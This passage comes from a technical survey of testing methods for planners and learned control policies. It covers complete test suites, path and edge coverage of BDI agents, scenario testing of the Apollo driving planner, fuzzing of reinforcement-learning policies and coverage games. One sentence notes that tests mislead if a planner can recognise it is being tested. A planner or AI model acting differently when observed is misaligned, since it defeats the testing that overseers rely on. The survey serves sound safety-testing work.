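Testing only the controller, rather than the whole train, also leaves less hidden state. A separate module updates the estimates of position and speed ten times a second. These estimates depend on what happened before, so the train as a whole has a practically unlimited number of internal states. The controller receives the estimates as inputs, which the tester can set directly, and has only six internal states of its own.

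Eder and colleagues defend complete test suites for software modules against the long-standing objection that the suites are too large for realistic systems, though they agree that nobody should use them on whole systems. Input classes make the suites much smaller without weakening the guarantee, and a tester can run the tests automatically and in parallel on rented computers. Most importantly, the source code of safety-critical software has to be available for inspection, so a program can count the states in the code. The suite then grows only polynomially with the number of states. Without that count, the tester would have to allow for extra states, and the suite would grow exponentially with their number.

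The case for the test suite depends mostly on the argument about source code, which implies that testing from outside is not enough when state is hidden. The suite is practical to run because someone has inspected the code. The tests then have to show that the code does the right thing in each state the inspection found.

Besides being large, complete suites are poor tests of a whole train. Each test takes the shortest route to a state, even if that route is physically unrealistic. In one example the train starts far from its destination, appears to be there one step later, and is far away again in the step after that. A controller should cope with such readings because a sensor may produce them, but the sequence doesn't resemble a journey. Every test begins with switching on the power, and many end while the train is still accelerating, so joining several together doesn't produce a realistic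 journey either. For the complete system, Eder and colleagues recommend long scenarios that follow the laws of physics and end with the train at rest. Passing the module tests proves that the code's logic is correct, but not that the code works with the hardware.

### Testing a robot's safety supervisor

Gleirscher and Peleska use the same approach for a supervisor, a small program that watches over a robot. The robot shares a work cell with a human operator and a spot welder. The supervisor must react to dangerous situations, such as the operator standing near the active welder, and let work resume when the danger has passed. It tracks three kinds of danger, each of which is inactive, active or under control, so it has at most 27 control states.

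The researchers build a probabilistic model of the operator, the robot and the welder, and a program searches it for a supervisor that keeps the risk within a limit. Another program translates this supervisor into C++. Verifying the translator would be very difficult, so they test its output instead. They derive a state machine from the same supervisor, generate a complete test suite with the H-method and run it on the C++ code. They also check that the code has the same number of control states as the state machine and the same conditions for moving between them. If it does, passing the suite proves that the code and the state machine always respond identically.

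A mistake in the test equipment could still hide an error in the code. To check for this, Gleirscher and Peleska make small changes to the code and run the test suite on each altered version. Every version must either fail a test or behave exactly like the original.

The proof covers only the step from the chosen supervisor to the code. Whether the supervisor keeps the risk acceptable depends on the probabilities in the model, for example how often the operator walks up to the welder. The suite would also pass code that faithfully translates a supervisor designed with the wrong probabilities.

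### Testing only what matters for safety

A planner that brakes too often is annoying, but usually less dangerous than one that fails to brake. Huang and Peleska (2021), in *Complete Requirements-based Testing with Finite State Machines*, let the tester treat these errors differently. They write a requirement as R(q, x, Z), which means that whenever the specification is in state q and receives input x, the output must belong to the set Z. In their example, a monitor has to slow a speeding train, and the correct response is to apply the service brakes. The emergency brakes would be hard on the passengers but would also stop the train, so Z includes both kinds of braking but excludes releasing the brakes.

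The safety requirement for the planner with the counter is to brake when the input is "obstacle". The tester can therefore ignore the planner's answers to "clear" and needs only the 8 sequences of length four that end in "obstacle". This halves the suite, but the number of sequences still doubles with every extra state.

Huang and Peleska offer two strategies. A system that passes the suite from their "exhaustive" strategy satisfies the requirement, but a system may also fail because of a harmless difference from the specification. A suite from their "complete" strategy fails only systems that violate the requirement. They recommend the exhaustive strategy in practice because the complete strategy usually needs more tests. In their evaluation, the exhaustive strategy took 20% to 60% less effort than testing for full agreement with the specification. For a safety case, failing a system over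 a harmless difference is the better kind of error, since a person can examine the failure and dismiss it.

Their theory covers only deterministic systems. They justify this by saying that safety-critical control systems must always be deterministic. That may be true of train brakes, but the restriction excludes a learned planner that draws its actions at random and a planner whose behaviour depends on the timing of its threads.

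### Finite suites for ioco

State machines like the one used for the train give one output for each input, but many planners can produce several outputs in a row, or none, or start to answer just as the next input arrives. In the last case, a tester about to send "obstacle" may find that the planner has already sent "go". The order of these messages may change when the same test is run again.

Simao and Petrenko show that a finite complete suite for ioco is still possible under two assumptions. The first is that the implementation has no more input states (states in which it can accept an input) than the specification. The second is that the implementation is "input-eager", meaning it never produces an output while an input is waiting. Two tests are then enough at each point where the messages could cross. In one the tester sends the input, and in the other it sends nothing and watches until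 the system falls silent.

Assuming that a planner is input-eager is a strong assumption, because many programs read their sensors only at the start of a cycle, then calculate for a while before sending a command. If an obstacle appears during the calculation, the planner sends a command based on the old sensor readings before it processes the report of the obstacle. Such a planner is not input-eager, and a test suite that assumes it is could miss the delay that causes a crash.

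Bonifacio and Moura show that if the tester can see the implementation's internal structure, a program can check conformance to a fixed specification in time proportional to the implementation's number of states. If the tester can only observe from outside, any complete test suite for ioco must, in the worst case, grow at least as fast as 1.61^m, where m is the number of states in the largest implementation under consideration. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 14,000 for m = 20 and 22 billion for m = 50. They also prove that the growth is still exponential under Simao and Petrenko's restrictions, so a better method of generating tests will not remove it.

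### Suites for nondeterministic machines

A tester can handle a nondeterministic specification by turning it into a deterministic one whose states are the sets of compatible states described earlier, but the number of sets can grow exponentially with the number of original states. Kocsis and colleagues consider a machine that accepts a sequence of the letters a and b if the letter n + 1 places from the end is an a. A nondeterministic machine can do this with n + 2 states by guessing which a is the right one. The equivalent deterministic machine has to store the last n + 1 letters, so it needs 2^(n+1) states. For n = 10, the deterministic machine has 2,048 states, compared with 12 for the nondeterministic one.

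The theory of "effectful automata" covers machines whose transitions involve something extra, such as a choice between several next states or a numerical weight. For a nondeterministic machine, the opening parts of the tests, called the state cover, can skip any set of compatible states that is the union of other sets they already reach. In the example, this reduces the state cover from 2,048 sequences to 12. For n = 10, with no allowance for longer detours, the whole suite has 432 tests before duplicates are removed, compared with 67,584 for the deterministic version.

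However, the smaller suite guarantees less. It is complete for nondeterministic machines when the same opening sequences can cover their sets of states. For n = 2, this class includes deterministic machines only if they have at most four states, whereas the longer classical suite covers larger deterministic machines.

A more serious limitation for planners is that Kocsis and colleagues assume a test always gives the same observable result. Their machine accepts a sequence if any of its possible runs accepts it, and they assume the tester can learn this from the test. A real planner shows only one run at a time, so a tester checking whether an output is possible has to repeat the test and hope the output appears. In principle, the theory also covers machines with probabilities, but the tester would have to know the exact probability of each output, and real tests provide only estimates. Kocsis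 and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

### Which planners satisfy the premises

A complete test suite proves something about a planner only if four premises hold. The tester must be able to reset the planner to its starting state before each test. The planner must not have more internal states than the tester assumed. If its behaviour varies, repeating a test must eventually produce every possible outcome. And the planner must behave in use as it did in the tests.

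For the train controller, a reset means switching the power off and on. A recurrent network's memory is a list of numbers, and the network is just as easy to reset if the tester can restore their initial values. A planner that saves maps or notes to a disk is harder to reset, because restarting the program doesn't erase them. The asteroid file on Deep Space 1 shows how such data can change a planner's behaviour without anyone noticing. An imperfect reset can also hide a fault. Suppose a planner drives on only if the number of clears before the obstacle is exactly three. If one clear from the previous test is still in its memory, the planner will count four and brake, and the tester will record a pass.

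A recurrent network that carries 64 numbers of 32 bits each has up to 2^2,048 internal states, and a test suite based on that bound would be too large to run. Perhaps only a few of these states lead to different behaviour. If there were ten such states and two possible inputs, the suite would need just 1,024 sequences. Eder and colleagues read the number of distinct states off the controller's code, but a tester cannot read it off a network. A tester can try to infer a state machine from the planner's behaviour, but this also relies on tests, which may miss a rare state.

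For planners whose memory can take many states but covers only a few recent inputs, a different assumption used by Kocsis and colleagues is more helpful. It limits how many inputs it takes to reach a state after the opening sequences, instead of limiting the number of states. If there are two possible inputs, a planner that looks only at the current input and the three before it can have as many as 15 internal states, including those from the first few steps, when its memory is not yet full. Each state is at most three inputs from the start. The same 16 sequences of length four are therefore complete for this planner, whereas a bound of 15 states would require 32,768. An engineer can guarantee such a limit by giving the network a fixed window of recent observations and no other memory.

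A short window doesn't reduce the number of inputs. The tests for the train and the robot need only one example from each input class because the code applies the same conditions as the model, and inspecting the code can confirm this. A neural network has no such conditions to inspect. It may brake for one picture of an obstacle and not for another that a person would put in the same class. With camera images as inputs, k is so large that even a network without memory (m = 1) would need more tests than anyone could run.

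A network that always takes its most probable action has only one possible outcome for a given sequence of inputs, so each test need only be run once if the environment is also deterministic. Tests must be repeated when the outcome depends on timing, as it did with the two threads on Deep Space 1. For the tester, a possible outcome that does not appear in any practical number of repetitions is equivalent to an extra internal state that no test reaches.

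A planner may behave differently in use than it did in the tests, depending on what happens after testing. Freezing the network's weights prevents it from learning anything new, but it can still reach states that only a long period of use would produce. A test of a few steps is weak evidence of how a planner will behave after it has been filling its memory for a month. Tests are also an unreliable guide to behaviour in use if the planner can recognise that it is being tested.

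Engineers who cannot satisfy these premises for the planner may still be able to satisfy them for a supervisor that sits between the planner and the brakes. A complete test suite is quite practical for a supervisor with a few dozen states, a reliable reset and code that the engineers can inspect. If the supervisor passes, it will override the planner whenever its specification requires it to, whatever is in the planner's memory. The specification still has to include the right situations, and the sensors have to report them.

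## Coverage of plans, code and learned policies

Few planners meet the assumptions that a complete test suite requires, so most testers settle for a coverage criterion. They choose a kind of element to count, such as the branches of a program or the states of a simulated world, and measure what share of them their tests exercise. The Remote Agent team knew of no way to do this for a planner. Researchers have since suggested several, which differ in how much the tester must be able to observe.

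Coverage of 100% means that the tests have exercised every element at least once. It doesn't mean that the planner behaved correctly, which only an oracle can decide, or that the tester has seen every possible outcome. For example, the truck's planner follows a rule with two branches, one for speeding up and one for braking. A single run from a standstill three cells from the wall exercises both, because the truck speeds up once and then brakes. This run always ends safely, so the tester finds nothing wrong, although the same planner can crash when it starts four, five or six cells away.

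Coverage also doesn't account for repetition. One passing test is enough to cover an element, but it gives almost no evidence about how often that element fails. Low coverage is easier to interpret than high coverage, because if no test has made the planner brake, the tests provide no evidence about how it brakes.

### Counting the paths through a plan library

In *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, Winikoff and Cranefield (2014) asked how many tests it would take to cover a library of hand-written plans. They studied belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, a common design for software that pursues goals in a changing environment. Beliefs are stored data about the world, goals arrive as events, and intentions are the plans the agent is carrying out.

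Each plan specifies the goal it serves, the conditions under which the agent may use it, and a sequence of steps, each of which is either an action or a further goal. In one of Winikoff and Cranefield's examples, an agent wants to go home. It can take the train if one is due, cycle if it has a bicycle and it isn't raining, or take the bus at any time. The agent starts any plan that currently applies. If a step fails, perhaps because the trains are late, the agent gives up that plan and tries one it has not yet used, and the goal fails only when no plans are left.

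A goal-plan tree shows all these possibilities at once. Below each goal are its alternative plans, of which one has to succeed, and below each plan are its subgoals, all of which have to succeed. Winikoff and Cranefield counted the paths through regular trees, in which every goal has j plans, every plan above the lowest level has k subgoals, and there are d layers of goals. If no step ever fails, the number of successful paths is

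n(d) = j × n(d − 1)^k, with n(0) = 1.

If n(d) is the number of paths through d layers of plans, then n(d) = j × n(d − 1)^k, with n(0) = 1, because the agent chooses one of j plans and can achieve each of that plan's k subgoals in n(d − 1) ways. For j = k = 2, one, two and three layers give 2, 8 and 128 paths. For j = k = 3, they give 3, 81 and 1,594,323.

Failure handling multiplies these numbers, because the agent can try another plan whenever one fails. Suppose a goal has two plans, each of which can succeed in s ways and fail in f ways. The goal then has 2s successful paths on which the agent's first choice works, and another 2fs on which the first choice fails and the other plan works. It has 2f² failed paths, because both plans have to fail and the agent can try them in either order. At the bottom of the tree, where Winikoff and Cranefield assume that each plan is a single action, s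 and f are both 1, so the goal has four successful paths and two failed ones. Higher up, a plan has an action before, between and after its subgoals, and it can fail at any of these steps.

The following table gives the results for j = k = 2.

| Layers of goals | Successful paths, no failure handling | Failed paths, no failure handling | Successful paths, with failure handling | Failed paths, with failure handling |
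|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 26 | 1,024 | 1,922 |
| 3 | 128 | 614 | 6,332,669,231,104 | About 18.2 trillion |

The three-layer tree has only 21 goals and 62 actions, but running all its paths at a thousand per second would take almost 780 years. For j = k = 3, there are about 10¹⁰⁷ successful paths with failure handling.

Real plan libraries are less regular, but they can still have a very large number of paths. Winikoff and Cranefield analysed a tree with 57 goals from a prototype that Daimler built to manage a business process. The tree has 294,912 successful paths without failure handling, and between about 10¹² and 3 × 10²⁰ with failure handling, depending on whether each plan at the lowest level has one action or four.

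A tester who runs the agent many times will also see few of the failed paths, on which it runs out of plans, because failure handling makes failure rare. If each action fails with probability 0.05, an agent with j = k = 3 and three layers of goals fails 72% of the time without failure handling and 0.81% of the time with it.

### All paths or all edges

Winikoff and Cranefield conclude that testing a whole BDI agent is infeasible. They use coverage of every path as their criterion, rather than an easier one, because they argue that an agent's history matters. A plan may behave differently after another plan has failed halfway and left its effects behind. Turning off failure handling would reduce the number of paths but also remove the agent's ability to recover, which is one of the main reasons for using this design. They therefore recommend supplementing testing with other kinds of evidence.

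Winikoff later examined an easier criterion, all-edges coverage, which requires the tests to take every possible step from one point in the program to the next, but not every combination of steps. The difference in the number of tests needed is largest when goals follow one another. Suppose an agent has to achieve ten goals in a row, each with two plans of one action, and stops if a goal fails. Each goal can go in six ways: either plan works at once, either plan fails and the other works, or both fail in either order. There are 1,747,626 paths through the ten goals, but 24 tests are enough to cover every edge. Eighteen of them end in failure at one of the first nine goals, and the other six reach the last goal and cover the six ways it can go. Those six tests also pass through all the earlier goals, so they can cover the ways those goals succeed without any extra tests.

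In *How Testable are BDI Agents* (2016), Winikoff calculated that four regular trees would need between 78 and 4,767 tests. His revised analysis, in *BDI Agent Testability Revisited* (2017), raised these numbers but did not change the overall finding. The last column of the table below gives the most tests that an ordinary program of the same size could need if 1% of its statements handled exceptions, a rate at the upper end of those found in surveys of real programs.

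| Plans per goal, subgoals per plan, layers | Actions | Successful paths | Tests for all edges | Tests for all edges of an ordinary program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 3 | 62 | 6.3 × 10¹² | 141 | 122 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 363 | 1.0 × 10¹⁰⁷ | 6,391 | 1,801 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 776 | 1.8 × 10¹⁵⁷ | 1,585 | 6,940 |
| 3, 4, 3 | 627 | 3.1 × 10¹⁸⁴ | 10,777 | 4,362 |

All of these suites are small enough to run automatically. Turning off an agent's ability to recover from failure hardly reduces the number of tests needed for all-edges coverage. By the same criterion, BDI agents are harder to test than ordinary programs in three of the four cases. The exception is the third agent, which needs fewer tests than an ordinary program might.

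The claim that belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents are untestable depends on requiring tests to cover every path, and most ordinary software is untestable by that standard too. Winikoff and Cranefield's comparison shows that an ordinary program of 363 statements without loops can have 5 × 10⁵⁷ paths. A BDI agent of the same size has far more, but a tester could never run all the paths in either.

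All-edges coverage is still a weak standard, and Winikoff describes it as a minimum. It can miss a fault that depends on a combination of two choices. Suppose the agent sets off home by bicycle, has a puncture and takes the bus instead. The next morning it decides to cycle to work, but its bicycle is still at the roadside. The tests could cover the puncture in one run and the morning ride in another, with no run that includes both.

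Some useful criteria fall between these extremes. A tester can cover pairs of choices, much as the Remote Agent team covered pairs of parameter values, or can cover all paths with only a few failures. The three-layer tree with 62 actions has 11,776 paths with at most one failed action, which is manageable in simulation. This approach doesn't scale to much larger trees. A tree with three plans per goal, three subgoals per plan and three layers has 1.6 million paths without any failure. If up to a tenth of the actions may fail, it has about 10⁴⁸ successful paths.

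Testers can't use the agent's own report of success as the safety oracle, whichever criterion they choose. Winikoff and Cranefield give the example of a traffic controller that achieves its goal by turning every light at a junction green. Conversely, a controller that has to send cars across a blocked bridge is right to report failure.

### Covering the code of a driving planner

Goal-plan trees describe planners whose alternatives are written out as plans. In a driving planner, much of the same structure is in ordinary program code. *SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) used that structure to test the planner of Baidu Apollo, an open-source self-driving system.

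Apollo's planner works on three levels. It first classifies the situation as one of 14 scenes, such as following a lane, turning right at traffic lights or making an emergency stop. Each scene consists of stages, for example stopping at the line, creeping forward and crossing the junction. The stages run shared tasks that calculate the car's path and speed. Kim and colleagues analysed the code and found 80 possible transitions between scenes, including staying in the same one. They tested 30 and left out the others because the simulator's maps lacked the necessary details, such as yield signs and parking spaces, or because the tests would have required changes to Apollo's configuration.

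They combined the 30 transitions with 32 ways in which a nearby vehicle might interfere, such as cutting in from the left while slowing down, to produce 712 starting scenarios. A genetic algorithm then varied the other vehicle's position, movement and initial speed. It chose which scenarios to vary further using a score based on the distance between the vehicles and on how far Apollo's car strayed from the centre and direction of its lane. Three oracles checked for collisions, for cars that stood still too long, and for failures to reach the destination or complete an emergency manoeuvre.

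The researchers ran 20,635 tests and found 520 hazardous behaviours. They sorted these by hand into 156 cases and then into 15 types with different causes, 14 of which were previously unknown. Only four of the types include collisions, and in most of the others the car got stuck or failed to pull over.

One cause was a small discrepancy in the map. Before planning a lane change, Apollo checks that the centres of the two lanes are close enough together. For lanes 3.5 metres wide, the limit is 3.8 metres, which includes a margin of 0.3 metres. On one road the distance was 3.88 metres, so the planner rejected the lane change without alerting the driver, and the car never reached its destination. Another type of failure occurred at stop signs, where Apollo stops the car by placing a virtual wall in front of it. Only the stop-sign scene can remove this wall. If the planner calculated a new route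 after the front of the car had crossed the stop line, it erased its planning history and classified the situation as ordinary lane following, so the wall remained and the car waited behind it indefinitely.

The tests covered 83.63% of the functions and 63.22% of the decisions in the parts of the planner that Kim and colleagues measured. A function counts as covered once the program has called it, while decision coverage is stricter because it also tracks which way the program went at each branch. The researchers attributed most of the gaps to start-up failures, system errors and settings that kept some code from running. In the right-turn scene, for example, the car always moved off too fast to enter the creeping stage, so the tests never exercised it. The coverage data revealed this gap, which a tester who looked only at the car's behaviour might have missed.

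The researchers take the coverage figures as evidence that their scenarios were diverse enough. But before calculating the percentages, they excluded code that no input can reach, code that runs only in a different configuration, and code for situations outside the scope of their tests. A planner could therefore have high coverage even though 50 of its 80 scene transitions are untested. The scenarios also included only one other vehicle, always travelling in the same direction as Apollo's car, and the coverage figures don't reflect that limitation.

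Decision coverage would not necessarily have exposed the two failures either. Testing an ordinary lane change and a rejected one can cover both results of the distance check without showing that 3.8 metres is the wrong limit. The stop-sign fault depends on the order of events, so one test could cover a normal stop and another a new route, and both would pass.

Kim and colleagues ran SafePlanner and three simpler versions for nine hours each to find out which parts of their method mattered. SafePlanner found ten distinct faults, and random testing found four. The version without the genetic algorithm found seven, as did the version that replaced SafePlanner's scenarios with random sampling. A difference of three faults is small, and the researchers don't report how much results vary between runs of the same version. The version without the genetic algorithm was still finding new faults after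 the full version had stopped finding them, so the gap might have narrowed with more time.

The researchers also wrote patches for four of the 15 types, including the lane-change and stop-sign failures. These four types account for 186 of the 520 hazardous behaviours. After patching, the targeted failures disappeared, and the team saw no side effects in later tests. The team did not patch the other types because that would have meant adding missing features or changing algorithms used in many other situations.

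### Counting the states that a learned policy visits

Code coverage is almost useless as a measure of how thoroughly a neural network has been tested. For every observation, the network multiplies the inputs by its weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function and repeats this layer by layer, so a single test can execute all of the code. A policy that brakes for pedestrians and one that ignores them can run the same program with different weights.

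Some testers have therefore looked inside the network. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) mentions earlier work on image-processing networks that searched for inputs that activate previously inactive neurons. This requires access to the network, and testers learn little about whether a policy is safe from knowing that a neuron has been active.

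Another option is to count the world states the policy visits. When the truck is between zero and six cells from the wall, it has 21 possible combinations of distance and speed. A safe run from a standstill at six cells visits six of them, or 29%. No set of runs from a standstill can reach 100%, because a truck that starts at rest no more than six cells from the wall can never be six cells away at speed 2.

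Most states contain continuous quantities, so the tester has to divide each quantity into intervals, often called bins. With n quantities and b bins for each, there are bⁿ cells. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports coverage for several bin sizes. On an aircraft collision-avoidance task, its method covered 11% of the cells with five bins and 1.2% with ten. The tests were the same in both cases, so a coverage percentage means very little without the bin size. It is more useful for comparing two sets of tests on the same grid.

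Visiting more states doesn't necessarily expose more failures. In a task where several agents must move without colliding, He and colleagues' method covered 0.059% of the cells and found 85 crashes on average. A competing method covered 0.021% and found about 185, most of them near the edge of the permitted area. Those crashes provide many examples of one weakness, but the search that found them is a poor test of whether the middle of the area is safe.

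### Whether coverage helps to find faults

A testing program can also use coverage while it runs, by keeping the tests that lead to something new and varying them. This works well for ordinary software, where reaching new code often means reaching new behaviour. In 2022, Pang and colleagues applied the idea to learned policies in a tool called MDPFuzz, which became a standard baseline for later methods.

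MDPFuzz estimates how familiar a sequence of states is by fitting a statistical model to the sequences it has already seen. The familiarity of a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on is

p(s₀) × p(s₀, s₁)/p(s₀) × p(s₁, s₂)/p(s₁) × …

MDPFuzz estimates how familiar a sequence of states is by multiplying how common the starting state is by how common each next step is from the current state. It keeps a modified test if the policy earns a lower reward than it did on the original test, or if the sequence is sufficiently unfamiliar. It also prefers to modify tests whose reward changes a lot after a small disturbance. Pang and colleagues reported that MDPFuzz found more faults than a version that ignored familiarity.

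Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2024). They found serious errors in the original program. On the task with several moving agents, for instance, it stored the final state of each run instead of the initial one, so later tests began where earlier ones had finished. The published code also included the simpler version for only one of the four tasks, and even there the program still calculated the familiarity of each run without using it, which slowed it down. After the team corrected the program and added the missing versions, the simpler version found more faults on three of the four tasks.

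They then reimplemented both versions from the published description and compared them on seven tasks, with 5,000 tests per run. The simpler version found at least as many faults on every task, including 175% more on the aircraft task and 33% more in a driving simulator. Both versions beat random testing on six tasks, so the rest of the method was useful. Calculating familiarity more than doubled the total running time on every task except driving.

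The researchers tried other settings for the familiarity model, including 20 combinations of two of its parameters, but found none that justified using it. They also noticed that most familiarity values were close to either zero or infinity. Such a measure can't rank tests finely, so the study is strong evidence against this way of measuring familiarity but weaker evidence against guiding tests by novelty in general.

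CureFuzz, a tool by He and colleagues, measures novelty differently, using two small neural networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to predict the first one's output on the states that the tests visit. The prediction is usually good for familiar states and poor for new ones, so the size of the error indicates how new a state is. CureFuzz averages the error over a run and combines it with the reward, where a low value suggests that a crash may be near, and with the effect of a small change to the starting state. It then favours tests with a high combined score.

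CureFuzz found more crashes than MDPFuzz with all five policies that He and colleagues tested. It found an average of 295 crashes for one driving policy, compared with 120 for MDPFuzz, and 658 for a walking robot, compared with 126. But MDPFuzz is a weak baseline if its familiarity measure slows it down without helping it find more faults. CureFuzz's measure takes much less computation, which leaves more time for running tests. A better comparison would run CureFuzz with and without its novelty measure for the same number of tests, as Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues did for MDPFuzz.

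### Many crashes or many different faults

If a testing tool is scored by the number of crashes it finds, it can score well by finding the same fault repeatedly. The truck crashes from many starting positions, but every avoidable crash comes from one of four bad decisions. An engineer learns more from one example of each decision than from a thousand examples of the most common one.

He and colleagues therefore also counted distinct crashes, treating two crashes as the same if they fell into the same cell of the state grid. For the driving policy above, CureFuzz found 10 distinct crashes and MDPFuzz found 9 when each quantity was divided into five bins. With 100 bins, CureFuzz found 89.4 and MDPFuzz found 29.8. CureFuzz thus found 11% or 200% more distinct crashes, depending on how finely the states were divided, and neither percentage measures how many faults need repair.

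In a study of fault diversity, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues instead described each run by how the policy behaved. For a simulated moon landing, they used the spacecraft's horizontal position and vertical speed when it first touched the ground. They divided the possible combinations into a 50-by-50 grid and searched for tests that filled as many cells as possible. One of their search methods, MAP-Elites, keeps the test with the lowest reward in each cell and varies the kept tests to produce new ones. Another, Novelty Search, looks only for new behaviour, regardless of reward.

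On the moon-landing task, MAP-Elites found up to 206% more failures than random testing and filled 189% more cells with failures. On a simulated taxi task, it found at most 12% more failures than random testing, and Novelty Search found 23% fewer. Novelty Search's results also depended on which measurements described behaviour. On a walking task, it found 90% more failures than random testing with one pair of measurements and about 20% fewer with another.

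The researchers also measured how much the final states of the failed runs differed. In the moon landing, these states were up to 30% less varied than those from random testing. The researchers suggest that the spacecraft touched down in many different ways but then often crashed on the same edge of the landscape. Whether these crashes reflect one fault or many depends on whether the policy made its mistake before or after the first contact, which neither measurement shows.

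Where a full model is available, testers could answer this question with the fault analysis by Jain and colleagues, because it traces each crash back to a decision. Without a model, they have to do this work manually. Kim and colleagues had to go through Apollo's internal messages to reduce their 520 hazardous behaviours to 15 causes.

### Hidden state and repeated runs

All these criteria count elements in recorded runs. The table shows what the tester needs to count them, and what happens if the same test takes a different path on a rerun.

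| Criterion | What the tester has to record | If a repeated test takes another path |
|---|---|---|
| Paths or edges of a plan library | Which plans the agent chose and which steps failed | Each run counts for the path it took, but the test doesn't guarantee that path |
| Functions or decisions in code | Which parts of the code ran | The same |
| States visited | The observable state at every step | Coverage grows with repetition, so comparisons need equal numbers of runs |
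| Familiarity or prediction error | The observable state at every step | A test can look new by chance |
| Cells of a behaviour grid | The chosen measurements of each run | One test can belong to several cells |

A tester who sees only a BDI agent's actions can't always tell which plan it is using. In Winikoff and Cranefield's example, the train and bus plans both end with the agent walking home. A log of the agent's choices shows which plan it is using, even if its beliefs remain hidden. Similarly, counters in a driving planner's code show which parts of the code have run.

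But a coverage criterion that leaves out the planner's memory treats different situations as the same. When the truck is one cell from the wall at speed 2, it is in danger if its brake can still fail and safe if the one possible failure has already happened. A visit in either condition covers the cell on a grid of distance and speed. Apollo's failure at the stop sign shows the same problem with covering program code. The planner ran its ordinary lane-following code when it no longer stored the reason it had stopped.

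A tester who can read the memory can add it to the state, but the number of cells quickly becomes unmanageable. For the recurrent network described earlier, dividing each number in the memory into just five bins would multiply the number of cells by about 5 × 10⁴⁴.

Coverage also depends on how many times each test is run. If the truck starts from a standstill three cells from the wall and its brake works, it visits three of the 21 combinations of distance and speed. If the first brake command fails, it visits four, two of them new. Repeating this test can therefore raise coverage from 14% to 24%. The gain is real because the tester has seen another outcome, but a tool that repeats every test ten times will appear more thorough than one that runs each test once.

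Randomness can also mislead a search for new behaviour. In the driving simulator that MDPFuzz and CureFuzz use, the other vehicles choose their direction at random at junctions, and Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues knew of no way to control this completely. A test may look new only because another car happened to turn left, and the search will then keep an ordinary starting position. MAP-Elites would have a similar problem, since it keeps the run with the lowest reward in each cell and would tend to select tests whose reward was low by chance. In their study of fault diversity, the same researchers avoid this by fixing the random choices, so their coverage figures leave out what the policy might have done under different random choices.

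The small suites for all-edges coverage also assume that the tester can decide which actions fail. If the tester has to wait for failures, an edge that requires two particular actions to fail, each with probability 0.05, will appear on average in one run out of 400. The tester then needs 1,197 runs for a 95% chance of covering that single edge, more than eight times the 141 tests in the whole suite for the smallest agent. A tester can avoid some of this effort by watching each run and choosing the next input based on what the system has just done.

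## Adaptive tests and coverage the tester can guarantee

A test with all its inputs fixed in advance works only while the system behaves as the tester predicted. *Synthesizing Adaptive Test Strategies from Temporal Logic Specifications* (Bloem, Fey and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a traffic light where a farm road crosses a highway. A camera must photograph any car that races off from the farm road as soon as its light turns green. To test the camera, the tester has to make the waiting car disappear one step after the light changes. But the specification requires only that a waiting car eventually gets a green light. If the test always removes the car at step 6, it triggers the camera only when the light turns green at step 5. An adaptive test waits for the green light and then removes the car, so it works however long the wait is.

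Researchers often describe this kind of testing as a game in which the tester chooses the inputs and an imaginary opponent chooses among the system's possible responses. They use the opponent to work out the worst case, so the results hold whatever the real system does.

### The node coverage game

*Coverage Games for Testing Nondeterministic Systems* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2013) uses a game between a tester and an opponent to calculate how much coverage the tester can guarantee. It represents the system as a graph in which each node stands for a group of situations that the tester treats as equivalent. A pebble marks the current node. The tester chooses the next move at some nodes, and the opponent chooses at the others. The tester tries to visit as many different nodes as possible, while the opponent tries to keep that number low.

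A strategy is a rule that picks the next node from the sequence of nodes visited so far. The maximal coverage guarantee from a starting node r is

mcg(r) = max over σ₁ of min over σ₂ of ν(play(r, σ₁, σ₂)).

Here σ₁ is a strategy for the tester, σ₂ is a strategy for the opponent, and the play is the infinite sequence of nodes that the two strategies produce together. The function ν counts the distinct nodes in the play, or adds up their weights if some nodes matter more than others.

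One of their examples has four nodes. From v0 the tester can go to v1 or v2. Both lead to v3, where the opponent chooses whether to go to v1 or v2. The opponent can return to the tester's first choice every time, so the tester never sees the other node. The tester can therefore guarantee visiting only three of the four nodes.

The opponent needs memory to do this. If it always went from v3 to v1, the tester could start with v2 and cover all four nodes. The tester could also cover all four by restarting the system, choosing v1 in the first run and v2 in the second. Wang and colleagues extend their analysis to games with restarts.

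The coverage a tester can guarantee is a fairer target than 100%. Covering three of four nodes is a poor result if the tester could have forced the system into the fourth, but not if the system could avoid it. Coverage below the guaranteed level always means that better testing was possible.

### How hard the guarantee is to calculate

Wang and colleagues prove that deciding whether the guarantee is at most a given number is NP-complete. If the answer is yes, the proof is a strategy for the opponent that keeps coverage at or below that number. A program can check such a strategy quickly, but no known method always finds one in a reasonable time.

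The proof that the problem is this hard turns a standard puzzle, Boolean satisfiability, into a coverage game. The puzzle has n variables, which can be true or false, and m clauses. Each clause lists conditions, such as "x₁ is true" or "x₂ is false", and at least one of them must hold. In the game, the opponent first goes through the variables and visits either the "true" node or the "false" node for each. The tester then picks a clause, and the opponent has to move to a node that satisfies it. If the opponent's first choices satisfy every clause, the opponent can always return to a node it has visited, and the tester covers m + 2n + 1 of the m + 3n + 1 nodes. Otherwise, the tester picks a clause that those choices don't satisfy and gains at least one more node. With three variables and two clauses that can both be satisfied at once, the guarantee is 9 nodes out of 12.

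In an earlier version of the game, by Chatterjee, de Alfaro and Majumdar, the tester tries to cover propositions, which are labels that several nodes can share. The node game is the special case in which every node has its own label. Deciding what coverage the tester can guarantee in the earlier version is PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists believe is harder than NP-complete. Wang and colleagues suggest that their result could make coverage analysis more efficient, but an NP-complete problem can still be impractical on a large graph. The result also helps the tester less than the opponent, because only the opponent is sure to have a best strategy with a short description.

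### Repeating tests that go off course

For practical testing, Wang and colleagues suggest a simpler method, which uses existing tools to generate test cases as paths through the graph, assuming the system will follow them. When the system takes another branch, the tester restarts it and runs a test case chosen at random from those that still contain an uncovered node.

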